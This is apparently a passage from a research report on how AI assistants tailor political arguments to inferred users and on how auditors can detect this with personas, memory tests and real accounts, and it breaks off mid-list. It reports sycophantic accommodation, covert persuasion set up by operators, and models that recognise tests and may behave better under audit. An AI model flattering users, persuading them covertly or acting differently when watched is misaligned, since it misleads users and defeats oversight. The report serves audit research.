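An operator can give an assistant a goal in one sentence. A campaign could tell its assistant to argue for the carbon tax, choose the argument that best suits each user, and never mention that it is doing so. This would require no further training. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 similar instructions, and in another test 14 of 15 models pushed an operator's goal.

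The model may also be unable to tell what its answer is for. OpenAI notes in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec that a model used through another company's software cannot know whether there is a user separate from the operator. If the operator asks in the system prompt for an argument for the carbon tax that would appeal to the owner of a small haulage firm, the answer might go to a copywriter preparing a leaflet or straight to the haulier.

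The developer can do the same on a much larger scale by training the model toward a goal or adding instructions that even operators cannot see. Some of these goals are benign and public. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an October 2025 update trained GPT-5 Instant to direct people in distress to real-world crisis resources. If the assistant chose a different appeal for each person, it would be tailoring its persuasion, though for a purpose most people would support.

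A developer could use the same methods to promote its own products or political interests. OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Commercial pressure could still work against that intention. OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model more personalised in May 2026, and Axios noted in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) that the changes could make people rely on it more.

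### What memory adds

Assistants with memory usually add notes about the user to the hidden text the model receives at the start of a conversation. An instruction to personalise encourages the model to use those notes, whether or not they are relevant to the question.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* tested this with real histories. For two weeks, 38 American college students used the study's chatbot for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked several models for personal advice, with and without these histories, and measured how often the models avoided telling users they had done something wrong.

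A memory profile condensed from the student's history increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. The full conversation history made Llama 25% more agreeable, but an artificial conversation unrelated to the student also made it 15% more agreeable. Much of Llama's increase may therefore have come from having a long conversation in its context, rather than from information about the user.

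The researchers also had two models explain political topics, and the students rated how closely the explanations reflected their own views. These ratings were higher only when the model had accurately inferred the student's politics, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the views of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 inferred those of 45%. With only 38 students, the estimate is rough, but the result is direct evidence that an assistant's guess about a real user's politics can affect its answers.

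Benchmarks of long-term memory cover more models and use invented users. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models sets of 4 to 16 memories, followed by a question. In 200 cases, the memories recorded a belief or trait that should not have affected the answer. The median model adjusted its answer to fit that belief or trait in 97.8% of these cases, and the best model, GPT-5.2, did so in 59%. In another 200 cases, the memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life, and they inappropriately affected the median model's answer in 53%.

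Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find cases that made models fail, so these figures don't measure how often memory distorts ordinary answers. They also counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. GPT-5.2's 59% therefore means that between 26% and 59% of its individual answers were bad, depending on whether the bad answers were spread across many cases or concentrated in a few. Removing memory substantially reduced the sycophancy, though, so memory did make a difference.

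*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models when given no personal information, a user profile, retrieved conversations, or both the profile and the conversations. Personalisation worsened sycophancy by an average of 61.7% and irrelevant use of personal details by 45.9%.

It also worsened what they call preference narrowing by 41.7%. To measure this, they gave models 100 open-ended requests for advice on behalf of 50 invented people. For each request, they collected every option the models had suggested to anyone, marked which would be useful to each person, and checked which of those the models had left out of their answers for that person. They also tested whether the omissions correlated with traits such as gender, age or economic status.

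An assistant does not need a goal for accommodation or narrowing to occur, and memory does not give it one. It may leave out an option simply because the option seems unlikely to interest someone like the user. The user still sees a selection based on who the assistant thinks they are, without knowing what is missing. If an operator gives the assistant a goal, the same memories can help it choose which arguments to use.

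### When adaptation is what the user wants

A natural reply is that most adaptation is useful and people would complain if it stopped. For example, someone who has told an assistant that they are vegetarian does not want to repeat it every time they ask for a recipe.

PersistBench supports this reply. Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 cases where the model needed its memories to answer well. When they showed the model only memories that closely matched the question, sycophancy fell from 88% to 14% of cases, but the share where it failed to make full use of helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Instructing the model to sort memories by relevance and never treat the user's beliefs as facts worked better, reducing the failures while preserving more of the benefit.

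Users' satisfaction is not enough to show that an adaptation is good for them. The gameable users in Williams and colleagues' experiments gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged their addictions. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that personalisation was working.

The reply also assumes that the assistant is adapting for the user's own purposes. The haulier may be glad that the assistant remembers his business when he asks about fuel costs, but that doesn't mean he agrees to let a campaign use the same memory to choose how to win his vote.

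### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. The highest rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them. They are followed by OpenAI's other instructions, then the operator's, then the user's, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. Among its highest commitments, OpenAI says it will not let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life.

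Political even-handedness has less protection. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version banned targeted political manipulation at the highest level, but the rule to assume an objective point of view was only a user-level default, which operators and users can override. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* likewise tells models to avoid steering users with an agenda of their own, but leaves most guidelines open to change.

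An operator can therefore deploy a chatbot that argues for the carbon tax. The rules may also let the chatbot give the student one argument and the haulier another, because a model could reasonably treat two accurate arguments for the same policy as ordinary advocacy rather than manipulation.

In its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI lets personalisation override only guidelines, the lowest level of its rules. It encourages other companies that use its models to do the same but does not require it. Later revisions to the rules address other ways an assistant could come to act on its guess about a user. OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" in September 2025 and guidance on handling false or unsupported premises in August 2026.

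The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on how the model influences people. It tells Claude to change beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or if the person would be upset to find out, the constitution treats that as a warning sign of manipulation. Operators may restrict or adjust what Claude does but may not turn it against the users it serves. By default, Claude should be even-handed on politics and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, though operators can change some of these defaults.

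The disclosure test catches covert tailoring better than a ban on false or misleading arguments does, because it applies even when every argument is accurate. The haulier might well be upset to learn that the assistant had chosen which argument to give him based on a guess about his politics. But the model has to apply the test itself, and it may not recognise its tailoring as something to disclose.

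Models also do not always follow their developers' rules, as OpenAI acknowledges of its own models. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier version of Claude's constitution, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's rules. GPT-4.1's weak points included the rule against political manipulation. Both models are now old.

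## Audits with scripted users

A developer's rules describe how it wants its models to behave, so an outsider who wants to know how an assistant actually treats different people has to compare the answers they get. The usual method is a persona audit, in which scripted users who differ only in identity ask an assistant the same question. It copies older studies of discrimination, in which researchers send employers or politicians letters identical except for the sender's name.

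### How a persona audit works

An auditor who suspects that an assistant is tailoring its case for a carbon tax would take five steps:

1. Fix the question. Every scripted user ends by asking, in the same words, whether the country should adopt a carbon tax.
2. Vary one identity cue. One script mentions a graduate seminar and the other a haulage firm, while length, spelling and everything else stay the same. If the haulier also made typing mistakes, the auditor could not tell which cue had mattered.
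3. Repeat each cell, meaning each combination of assistant, question and persona. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same script produces different answers on different runs.
4. Score the answers blind. Whoever scores them, a person or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers), must not know which persona received them. The auditor therefore masks phrases such as "for a haulage firm like yours".
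5. Subtract the difference between repeated runs of the same persona.

The last step needs a measure of how much two answers, *x* and *y*, differ. A simple one is *d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if they open with different arguments and 0 if they open with the same one. Then

effect of persona = average *d* between personas − average *d* within a persona

The first average covers pairs in which one answer went to the student and the other to the haulier. The second covers pairs of answers to the same persona, weighting the two personas equally. If the persona makes no difference, the two averages will differ only by chance.

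Suppose the assistant opens with the fairness argument in 70% of its answers to students and 40% of its answers to hauliers, and with the market argument in the rest. An answer to a student and an answer to a haulier will open differently 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). But two answers to students will also differ 42% of the time, and two answers to hauliers 48%, an average of 45%. The persona therefore accounts for only 9 of the 54 percentage points. An auditor who didn't subtract the 45% would overstate the tailoring by a factor of six.

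Scores with a direction, such as support for the tax from 0 to 10, are easier to handle. The auditor can subtract one persona's average from the other's, and random variation will tend to cancel out. It still determines how many answers the audit needs. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference and 5% risk of a false alarm, the number per persona is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *s*² ≈ 15.7 / *s*²

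where *s* is the difference in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175 answers per persona, and detecting 0.1 takes about 1,570. When an assistant opens with the fairness argument about half the time, 0.1 standard deviations is 5 percentage points, so an auditor needs about 1,570 answers per persona to tell 50% from 55%.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Three answers from one conversation resemble each other, so they contain less information than answers from three separate conversations would. 1,570 answers to one question give a precise result only for that question, and the result may not hold for another question.

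### Six systems and five topics

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) applied this design to six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. It ran 7,500 conversations about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In each, the scripted user chatted for seven messages, revealing a view in the process, then asked the question and pressed twice for a direct answer.

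Two LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the answers and agreed in 94% of cases. Both were also among the systems tested, so Timoneda recalculated the results using each judge alone, and the main findings held.

Most earlier audits recorded a refusal only when the model explicitly declined to answer. Timoneda also counted an answer as a refusal if it described both sides without endorsing either, and treated refusal as a result in its own right. On abortion, the systems differed widely in how often they refused and in the positions they took when they didn't. The scale in the table runs from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

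| System | Share of answers that refused | Average position, from lowest to highest across user identities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None taken |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly every user and adjusted its position toward their politics. It told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. Gemma 4 refused all 900 times. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only 3% of its answers to everyone else. If an auditor scored every refusal as a neutral 5, all the systems except GPT-5.5 would look balanced.

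The positions of the systems that usually refused are less certain because they are based on a minority of answers that may be unusual. As a worst-case check, Timoneda gave every refused answer whichever extreme score would most weaken the pattern. On abortion, only GPT-5.5 still showed accommodation.

A system that refuses to answer the test question can also have leaned toward the user earlier in the conversation. Before that question, DeepSeek and Mistral replied to the user's own remarks about abortion, and each reply leaned further toward the user than the one before. In the last of these replies, DeepSeek averaged 2.92 with strong conservatives and 6.91 with strong liberals. An auditor who scored only the answer to the test question would miss this.

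Most of the systems' answers on climate change varied little with the user's views. On a scale where 10 represented the scientific consensus, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged more than 9.8 with both strong sceptics and people who strongly accepted the evidence. Gemma also supported the consensus when it took a position, but it declined to take one in almost half of its answers to sceptics. Grok averaged 6.78 with strong sceptics, and about a quarter of its answers to sceptics called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Every system condemned Nazism to both sympathetic and neutral users.

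All six systems accommodated users on pizza. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy rather than an inability to adapt. The pizza results show that the systems can adapt, but not whether their developers decided where they should stop. The restraint could be a side effect of training, and Timoneda acknowledges that the audit measures behaviour, not intent.

Repeating an audit can reveal changes that an average would hide. Timoneda had put the same abortion script to Grok 3 in February 2026. Grok 3 accommodated users on both sides, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Their averages differed only slightly, at 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, with refusals scored at 5. Grok 4.3 was also the only system whose answers about gun control followed the user's revealed views on abortion.

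With 50 conversations per persona, a comparison of two personas can reliably detect only differences above about 0.56 standard deviations. Pooling several answers or identities lowers that threshold somewhat. The audit was large enough to find the swings on abortion but could have missed subtle tailoring. Timoneda also accessed the three commercial systems through their developer interfaces, which leave out the memory and hidden instructions of the consumer apps.

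### Who the model thinks is asking

Auditors usually include a control with no persona, assuming that a user who reveals nothing will get the model's own view. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, give reason to doubt this. In April 2026 they put questions from three political questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected 30,990 responses. Some questions began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", others said "progressive Democrat" instead, and others had no introduction.

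Törnberg and Schimmel compared the models' responses with those of real Democrats and Republicans on 500 questions that divide the two parties. When the user gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. For a conservative user, the share fell to between 14% and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. For a progressive user, it rose to between 85% and 93%.

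The models moved much further for conservative users. The main measure was how far a model's answers were from each party's typical answers. By this measure, the shift toward Republicans was eight times the shift toward Democrats. The ratio is smaller when measured by share of questions, with shifts of 28 to 62 percentage points toward Republicans and 10 to 17 toward Democrats. Some of the imbalance arises because the models started close to the Democrats and had little room to move closer.

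Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive user and 19% for the conservative user. Asked to describe the user, they said a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of 353 responses, often because of the multiple-choice format. Telling the models that the user was an AI researcher barely changed their answers, as one would expect if they had already assumed it.

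A control with no persona therefore leaves the model to infer who the user is. In Timoneda's results, Grok averaged 9.64 on climate change with users who had revealed nothing, but only 8.35 with users who strongly accepted the evidence. Talking about the topic beforehand may have changed its answers whatever the user believed. Comparing personas with each other is safer than comparing them with the control, since each has had a conversation of the same length on the same subject.

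One objection to the experiment is that a model might take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative view, and so be following instructions rather than accommodating the user. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models expected the asker to want a Democratic answer even without an introduction. This shows that the models form expectations about the asker, but the two researchers accept that the introduction could still have worked partly as an instruction. Timoneda's scripts are less open to this objection because the users reveal their views in small talk and then ask a neutral question.

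The eightfold asymmetry may not apply outside these questionnaires. On abortion, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79 with users who had revealed nothing, so it moved about 2 points toward strong conservatives and 1.6 toward strong liberals. *Framing the Narrative*, which tested how ten models respond to slanted wording and assumptions, found the opposite imbalance. Broadly liberal versions of a question moved answers by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and conservative versions by 0.23.

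### What developers test

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports an early persona audit by OpenAI of its own product. The researchers took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the users had different names. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so it may have the name even if the user never mentioned it in the conversation. The researchers could not replay whole conversations, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else.

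A language model then compared the replies and looked for harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. Chance alone will sometimes produce that pair, but it will produce the reverse just as often, so Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. This corrects for chance, as subtracting the difference between repeated runs does. They found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, wrote stories.

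One of their examples shows why an audit needs many questions. When a user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, ChatGPT's mix of teaching and engineering projects depended on the user's name. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

OpenAI now routinely runs the name test on the models it releases. The system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, describes a version with more than 600 prompts chosen to provoke bias. The user gives a typically male or female name and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. The score for harmful differences, where lower is better, did not improve steadily. It was 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI ran the test again for GPT-5.6. However, the test measures gender stereotypes,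 so a model could pass while giving conservatives and liberals quite different political answers.

When developers test for political bias, they usually vary the slant of the question instead of the user. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, each from five political perspectives. On immigration, for example, the neutral prompt is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the most conservative one includes the claim that "our country is being invaded". An LLM judge scores each answer for five kinds of bias, including amplifying the user's slant and emphasising one side when several deserve attention. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models, and OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed any political bias.

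According to Timoneda, Anthropic tests even-handedness by asking a model to argue opposing positions in paired prompts. Both companies' tests use single messages, and neither company's document on the subject covers how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

A slanted question reveals something about the person asking, so these tests should catch some accommodation. But two questions with different slants are also different requests, so a good answer to one may be a poor answer to the other. The tests would also miss the tailoring in the carbon tax case. A judge looking for asymmetric coverage would mark down the answers to the student and the haulier by about the same amount, because both leave out the case against the tax. The developer would learn that the assistant favoured the tax, but not that it had chosen its arguments to suit the user.

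### Users who do not state their views

In most audits, the scripted user states a party, an ideology or an opinion. Zaman and Garimella studied ChatGPT histories and found that real users seldom do this.

An audit's result can depend on which user traits the auditor varies. *Framing the Narrative* gave models survey questions from 2,700 invented users with different combinations of ideology, race, gender, age and education. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to self-described liberals and conservatives were 0.61 points apart on a five-point scale, and GPT-6 Luna's were 0.68 points apart. The user's race, gender, age and education made very little difference. An audit that varied only those four traits would have found almost no accommodation.

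*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* separates two cues that audits often mix: a label for who the user is and an opinion the user states. It compares users with neither cue, one cue, and both. According to Timoneda, the study found that labels and opinions affect answers through separate channels. A model that ignores one may still respond to the other.

Word choice is a subtler cue. *Framing the Narrative* asked models the same policy questions in each side's vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The change in wording made models with published weights switch sides in 16.9% of pairs, and closed commercial models in 4.2%. The commercial models varied widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each switched in at most 0.9%.

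Some of these switches may be caused by the claim that "illegal" makes about the migrants, not by who the user seems to be. An auditor could separate the two effects by putting the loaded term in an earlier message and asking the final question in neutral words.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used real people's writing instead of stated views. They took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, added the same question to the end of each, and recorded how likely the model was to answer yes or no. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, benefits and politically charged facts. They also asked for salary recommendations, and none of the answers should have depended on who was asking.

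Both models in the study, Llama 3 and Qwen3, changed their answers depending on the user's traits. In some subject areas, their answers differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half the questions. On politically charged facts, their answers were more likely to fit a conservative outlook when the user was older and a liberal one when the user was younger.

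Counting statistically significant differences can make small effects look serious, because even a tiny shift in probability becomes significant over thousands of conversations. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, and those answers are the easiest to shift. But chance would produce significant differences on about 5% of questions, so it cannot explain a rate above 50%.

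The study does not isolate writing style, because people of different ages and backgrounds had also talked about different things. Neplenbroek and colleagues later found that the topic of a conversation predicts a model's later answers better than the user's traits do. To test style alone, an auditor would have to write the same earlier conversation in two styles. One study described above did this with African American Vernacular English, but few have done it for politics.

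Audits that rely on unstated cues also need to be much larger. Suppose an assistant shifts its answers by 0.3 standard deviations in response to a user's stated politics, and by just as much in response to its own guess when the user states nothing. If it guesses correctly with probability *a* and there are two equally common groups, the average difference between the groups shrinks by a factor of 2*a* − 1, because wrong guesses push the other way. With 69% accuracy, roughly what GPT-4o achieved from non-political debate posts, the factor is 0.38 and the difference falls to 0.11 standard deviations. The auditor then needs about 1,200 answers per persona instead of 175, so an audit large enough for users who state their politics could easily miss the effect when they don't.

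### Comparing arguments instead of conclusions

The audits described so far mostly score stance, meaning which side an answer takes. These scores detect accommodation but miss tailored persuasion, as in the carbon tax case. Timoneda's measure of refusals has the same limitation. Two users could each get a summary of both sides with no verdict, but one summary could contain three strong arguments for a ban and the other three strong arguments against it.

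An auditor looking for tailored persuasion has to score what lies between the question and the conclusion:

| Measure | How to score it | What tailoring might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Argument choice | Mark which arguments from a fixed list appear, which comes first, and how much space each gets | The student gets fairness and the haulier gets deregulation, in support of the same tax |
| Omitted facts | Mark each fact on a list of essentials as prominent, buried or missing | The haulier's answer leaves out the likely rise in his fuel bill |
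| Emotional appeal | Show a judge two answers and ask which relies more on fear, anger, guilt or pride | One group gets a calm explanation and the other a warning |

The auditor should write the lists before seeing any answers, ideally with people from both sides of the issue. Otherwise it would be easy to define "essential" to fit whatever the assistant left out. For each measure, the auditor then subtracts the difference within a persona from the difference between personas, as before.

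Style needs a separate score, since adapting it is usually helpful. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) uses several measures of how closely a model copies a user's style. One compares the lengths *a* and *b* of two successive messages using 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*), which gives 1 when they are equally long. A 180-word reply to a 20-word message scores 0.2. Others compare the use of pronouns, articles and similar small words, or count how many of the reply's words are new. If two users get answers that differ on these measures but contain the same arguments and facts, the assistant has adapted only its style. Length needs particular care, because a shorter answer will leave out more facts whoever receives it.

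*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) proposes a way to prevent unwanted differences between answers to different users. The system removes identity cues irrelevant to the question, generates a neutral answer, and then adapts the style while checking that the content is preserved. An auditor could generate a neutral answer the same way and count what each persona's answer adds or leaves out.

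Giving users different arguments does not prove that an assistant intends, or even tends, to persuade them, because some arguments may be more relevant to one user than to another. But relevance is a poor explanation if the haulier's answers contain more about tax relief for small firms than the student's do, and less about fuel costs. The auditor could also test the arguments on real people in a randomised experiment. If the assistant regularly gave each group the argument that persuaded that group most, even where another was more relevant, the evidence of tailored persuasion would be strong.

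Scoring answers this way also depends heavily on the judge. *Framing the Narrative* used three LLM judges to classify free-text answers as for, against or neutral. On the commercial models' answers, any two judges agreed only 40% to 58% of the time. The average effects were similar with each judge, but the share of the other models' free-text answers that were reversed by changes of wording was 7.8% by one judge's scores and 20.5% by another's. Deciding whether an answer buries a fact is probably harder than deciding which side it takes, so the auditor should have people score a sample too.

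### When a model recognises the test

A model might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The models Törnberg and Schimmel tested could infer from multiple-choice questions that the user was probably a researcher, and recent models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test.

OpenAI (2026) had GPT-6 Astra continue real coding tasks from inside the company to see whether it would suspect it was being tested. Its reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Apollo Research, an outside safety lab, found such awareness in 41% to 51% of runs in its own tests of deception and sabotage, depending on how much the model reasoned. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 very rarely reasoned about grading when continuing real ChatGPT and coding conversations, but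 did so much more often in some artificial tests, particularly impossible coding tasks.

These were not political audits, but they suggest that a scripted user should resemble a real one as closely as possible. A conversation that opens with a greeting, declares an ideology and then asks about abortion three times may not pass for a real one.

Comparing two personas can still give misleading results if the model detects signs of a test. If it then becomes more careful with everybody, it may treat the student and the haulier alike during the audit and differently afterwards, so the auditor would find no tailoring. The model could also exaggerate a difference if it infers that the researcher wants to see how it adapts its answers to a conservative.

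A developer can repeat its analysis without the runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra's serious misbehaviour on the coding tasks, and Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 barely changed. Most outside auditors cannot do this because they do not see the model's full reasoning. Even with the full reasoning, the check may miss some runs, because a model may recognise a test without writing so. Outside auditors can instead ask the same question in an obvious test and in a realistic conversation. If the gap between personas is much wider in the realistic version, the model probably behaves better when it recognises a test.

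### An audit that would catch more

An audit of tailored persuasion could use 40 questions on which people want advice or an opinion, and run each question 40 times per persona. The resulting 1,600 answers per persona are just enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations if the answers are close to independent. The auditor should compare personas within each question, since answers about carbon taxes will differ from answers about pensions regardless of the persona.

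Three versions of the audit would show which cues the assistant responds to. In the first, the users state their politics. In the second, they don't mention their politics and all write in the same style, but their earlier messages are about different things, such as a seminar or a haulage firm. In the third, only the style of the earlier messages differs. With two personas in each version, the audit would need 9,600 answers, fewer than half of the 22,500 that Timoneda collected on the five main topics. The earlier messages could be adapted from real conversations that people have agreed to share, which would make it harder for the assistant to recognise the test.

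The auditor would score stance, argument choice, omitted facts and emotional appeal in each version. That makes 12 comparisons. If they were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false alarm even with an assistant that treated everybody alike. The auditor should therefore choose one main comparison in advance, such as omitted facts in the second version, and treat the others as leads to follow up.

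The auditor could also test the method by planting some tailoring. This would mean running the same scripts on two assistants, one with a hidden instruction to promote the carbon tax with arguments suited to the user, and one with an instruction to promote it in the same way to everyone. A good audit would find a difference between personas in the first assistant and none in the second. If it missed the planted tailoring, then finding none in a commercial product would be very weak evidence that the product doesn't tailor its arguments.

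Where possible, the auditor should test the finished app, because an operator's hidden instructions apply only there. The auditor should also save every transcript and repeat the audit at each release. Timoneda could compare two versions of Grok only because the earlier conversations had been saved, and nobody can query Grok 3 any longer. But a scripted user has at most a few invented memories, so an audit of how an assistant uses years of someone's history must use real accounts.

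## Audits in real users' accounts

Most persona audits query a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send the model text and collect the reply. In the ChatGPT app, OpenAI adds hidden instructions, web search, saved memories, account details such as the user's name, and a router that can pass sensitive messages to a different model. An audit through the API misses any effect these additions have on the answer.

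### How the app differs from the API

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each 20 turns long. Half ran through the API and half in the ordinary chat window. Another language model played a user drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories, and research assistants copied its messages into the chat window by hand. The study graded ChatGPT's replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back.

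ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat window, and the gap was smaller. An auditor therefore cannot test through the API and apply a standard correction to estimate behaviour in the chat window. The API version of ChatGPT-5 also changed over time. In August 2025 it showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed on the same scenarios.

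These ratios are rough, since each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations and the graders agreed only moderately. But a much larger comparison, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), also found a gap. It put the same questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through the API and the chatbot interface at almost the same time. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and answers were 2.1 points more consistent from one run to the next. Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts or changing the model's settings did not reliably close the gap. The companies don't disclose exactly which version of a model their apps run, so some of the gap may come from comparing different versions.

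Both studies kept memory out of the comparison, so neither shows what an assistant does with a user's history.

### New accounts with planted memories

One way to test memory is to open new accounts and give them different political histories. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used three ChatGPT accounts. They tried to fill one account's memory with views typical of Republican voters and another's with views typical of Democrats, on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes. They turned memory off in the third account and used it both to represent a neutral user and to test custom instructions, the settings page where users can describe themselves.

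ChatGPT was slow to save these views to memory. The researchers entered the same statements up to ten times, and it stored nothing. They then discussed each view with it at length, and it saved the first, on abortion, after eight messages and the next two after a single sentence each. In the Republican account, it saved nothing after eleven messages in favour of gun rights. The two accounts therefore differed in how much their users had said as well as in their politics, which makes them difficult to compare cleanly.

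Karadal and Keküllüoğlu then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers often covered the same topics but gave different reasons. Answers to the Republican persona dealt more with the economy and local concerns, while answers to the Democratic persona dealt more with democracy and global concerns. This resembles the difference between the student's and the haulier's answers about the carbon tax. With eight questions and one account per persona, though, it is hard to tell whether this difference is a pattern or chance.

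Researchers can partly automate this method. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks, used synthetic accounts on five commercial assistants. A person logged in to each account and solved the tests that keep out bots, then a program typed the prompts and recorded the replies.

### Answers from people's own accounts

For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in spring 2025 to enter the same 13 prompts in their own accounts and paste the replies into a survey. They then compared these replies with the same models' answers through the API. When the prompt asked for five companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers but only 35% of the answers from real accounts. All participants kept personalisation on, so the study cannot separate the effect of memory from that of anything else the app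 adds.

The field study also suggests that scripted tests can exaggerate tailoring. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues repeated the film question through the API, stating the user's race or gender in the prompt. GPT-4o mini recommended *Little Women* to every woman and no man, and *Black Panther* to every Black user and 6% of white users. In the real accounts, ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to one of 400 people, 200 of whom were Black. Most of the group differences the researchers had planned to test were not statistically significant. The clearest exception was haircuts, which both assistants matched to the user's gender.

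Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, watched 20 people from an American university build a personal website in their own ChatGPT accounts. The participants mostly noticed personalisation in the content, such as hobbies and skills, rather than in the design or code. Each participant asked for something different, so their websites cannot show what ChatGPT would have built for someone else. In a separate experiment with 800 generated websites that varied only the user's name and age, design and code also differed. Online shops for women, for example, contained fewer files and less JavaScript. People may similarly notice when an answer about a carbon tax mentions their firm but not when it leaves out a cost.

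### An audit of the 2026 midterms

The most informative account audit so far is *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project. It reports the answers ChatGPT gave 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The researchers collected the answers from 31 October to 3 November, the last days before the vote.

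Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers never passed to ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts and recorded the replies. Political scientists chose the questions, which covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration's record, local election news and how to vote. One question was which Senate candidate in Texas to support if the cost of living mattered most.

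The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, then rated the four answers on a scale from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). They received the answers together in random order, without labels showing which had used memory. If a judge tended to rate answers too far to the left, this would affect all four, so the comparison would still be fair.

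The researchers report three main results:

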